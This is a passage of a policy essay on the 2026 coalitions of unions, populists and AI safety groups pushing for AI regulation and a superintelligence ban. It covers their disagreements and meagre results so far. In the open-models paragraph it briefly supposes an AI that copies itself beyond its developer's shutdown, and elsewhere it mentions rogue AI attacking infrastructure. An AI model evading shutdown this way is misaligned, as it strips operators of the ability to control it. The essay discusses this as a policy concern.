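The declaration does not mention data centres, water or electricity, which are what much of the public is angriest about. Protesters at the October walkout carried signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers". According to *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026), the movement against data centres is winning in both Democratic and Republican areas, and New York passed a statewide moratorium in June. Sanders has asked union leaders to press Congress for a national moratorium, Axios reported, but construction unions want the work, and the AFT does not support the proposal. Local moratoriums are of limited use against loss of control of AI, since a company that cannot build in New York can build in Texas.

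The declaration also avoids the difficulty of open models, which anyone can download and alter. It opposes AI monopolies, and preventing monopolies is a common argument for open models. But it also says that powerful systems need a mechanism that lets human operators shut them down promptly. The developer of an open model cannot switch off the copies on other people's computers, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Each user can still switch off their own copy, as a supporter of open models could point out, which is enough to deal with a broken product but not with a criminal or an AI that copies itself.

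Military use divides the allies as well. Joe Allen of Humans First, a group on the populist right, told Nguyen that people in New Orleans quickly agreed that AI alone should not control lethal weapons. The published principles are narrower, and the only weapons they mention are weapons of mass destruction. They also leave open whether to treat China as a treaty partner or as an enemy to be denied chips, the question that divided Sanders and Bannon.

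The allies also differ over how much power the state should have. The declaration calls for independent overseers with authority to prohibit dangerous systems, but many progressives would not trust Trump's appointees with that authority, and many conservatives would not trust a Democratic president's.

Working with AI companies causes trouble even inside the AI safety field. Employees of frontier companies helped the campaign for SB 1047, and Anthropic gave the bill qualified support after getting it weakened. The Future of Life Institute kept the industry out altogether in New Orleans. Excluding companies makes it easier to win the trust of unions, and the declaration's principle against regulatory capture would look odd if Anthropic had signed it. But it also excludes staff who know things about the newest models that nobody else does.

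### Objections from the left

Karpf thinks that campaigners should use the insiders' warnings as one more argument for stopping data centres, but not rely on the insiders themselves. He says they consider themselves cleverer than everyone else and therefore want the industry to regulate itself, or at most want governments to enforce what its leaders have agreed. He predicts that those promises will last only until they become inconvenient.

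This is a fair warning about executives, and Anthropic's draft bill is a good example of what worries him. But the warning is too harsh on the rest. The employees who signed July's letter asked the US government to act, and Coxon said private companies should not make these decisions on their own.

Karpf's second objection also applies to his own side. He would want strict federal regulation if Kamala Harris had won in 2024, but he does not trust Trump's administration to write it. He would rather slow the industry through fights over data centres until a later government has rebuilt its expertise. That position is consistent, but it depends on the dangers not arriving before a new president takes office. If they do, Bannon's idea of asking Trump to act is more urgent than it looks, even if Karpf dislikes it.

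The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) objects to the people Sanders and the union leaders appeared with. The speakers included Blackburn, who has promised to deport immigrants "whether it takes planes, trains or starships", and Amy Kremer, whose earlier organisation arranged the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The article argues that Sanders gave the far right legitimacy. It also calls the Future of Life Institute a lobby funded by the billionaires its speakers denounce, and mentions that in 2022 the institute offered $100,000 to a foundation linked to a Swedish outlet that promotes antisemitic conspiracy theories. The institute says it withdrew the offer after investigating the foundation and never paid.

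The article also claims, without evidence, that the event was meant to demobilise opposition to Trump. The worry about legitimacy is more serious, because an immigrant in Sanders's movement might well ask why he should help make Blackburn respectable. The 2025 campaign suggests a way to avoid this problem. Bannon put pressure on Republicans while consumer groups and unions worked on Democrats, and the ban failed without the two sides having to appear together.

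An article published in October by Pull the Plug, a British campaign against AI harms, shows how much critics can agree with the AI safety field without an alliance. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, the freelance writer Jones (2026) calls the warnings from Coxon and Hubinger "criti-hype" and complains that journalists repeat their numbers without asking for evidence. Yet he also writes that rogue AI might build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that these risks are serious. He wants companies to reveal what data they use and how their systems work, and citizens to have enough reliable information to choose the right rules.

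An AI safety researcher could support nearly all of that. Jones mainly objects to the messengers, who he thinks have exaggerated so often that people no longer believe them about anything. He would probably find it easier to work with a university scientist than with a former Anthropic employee, even if both gave the same warning.

### Objections from the AI safety field

Some people in the AI safety field fear that allies will make their cause partisan. The partners in the October walkout included the Women's March, Blue Future and a campaign called Schools Drop ICE, a reference to the immigration enforcement agency. A Republican who worries about superintelligence would feel out of place there. Liberals have already become more worried about extinction than conservatives are, and the gap could widen if "freeze AI" comes to sound like a Democratic slogan. Separate campaigns on the right,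 such as Humans First, reduce this danger, though Kremer's past is a problem for them.

Others fear that these alliances will make the field lose focus. The workers' letter would do little to stop a company from training a system it cannot control. Five days after publishing the declaration, the Future of Life Institute announced that Governor Ron DeSantis had told Florida's agencies to work with the institute on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This work has almost nothing to do with superintelligence, though it may help some families and is one of the few things the institute's alliances have produced that a state is supposed to carry out.

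The declaration is somewhat reassuring, because its signatories accepted the prohibition on superintelligence along with everything else. But a group can accept one demand on a list of 33 without working for it. A union with a limited budget will presumably spend it on the principles about jobs.

### Results so far

The alliances' clearest success was defeating the ban on state AI laws, though AI safety groups were a small part of that coalition. No legislature has prohibited superintelligence. It is too early to judge the new Pro-Human AI Coalition, because most state legislatures do not meet until January.

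The Future of Life Institute cites its own polling as evidence that most Americans share the alliance's views. Hardin (2026) reports in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that 83 percent of Americans agreed that humanity must stay in control of AI. But few people would tell a pollster that humanity should lose control, and respondents didn't have to give anything up to agree. The institute is also spending up to $8 million on advertisements in five states, so it evidently doesn't think that agreement is enough.

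The turnout in October was less impressive. Two dozen people outside OpenAI's office is very few for a movement backed by so many organisations, even if other cities did better. Far more people have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, but signing takes a minute and doesn't risk a day's pay, as walking out can.

If members spent money or influence on laws that mainly help their partners, that would be better evidence of a working alliance. SAG-AFTRA did this in 2024, when it lobbied for SB 1047 after getting its own bills. AI safety groups have not yet done as much in return. They could start by paying lobbyists to work on a law requiring employers to give notice before automating jobs.
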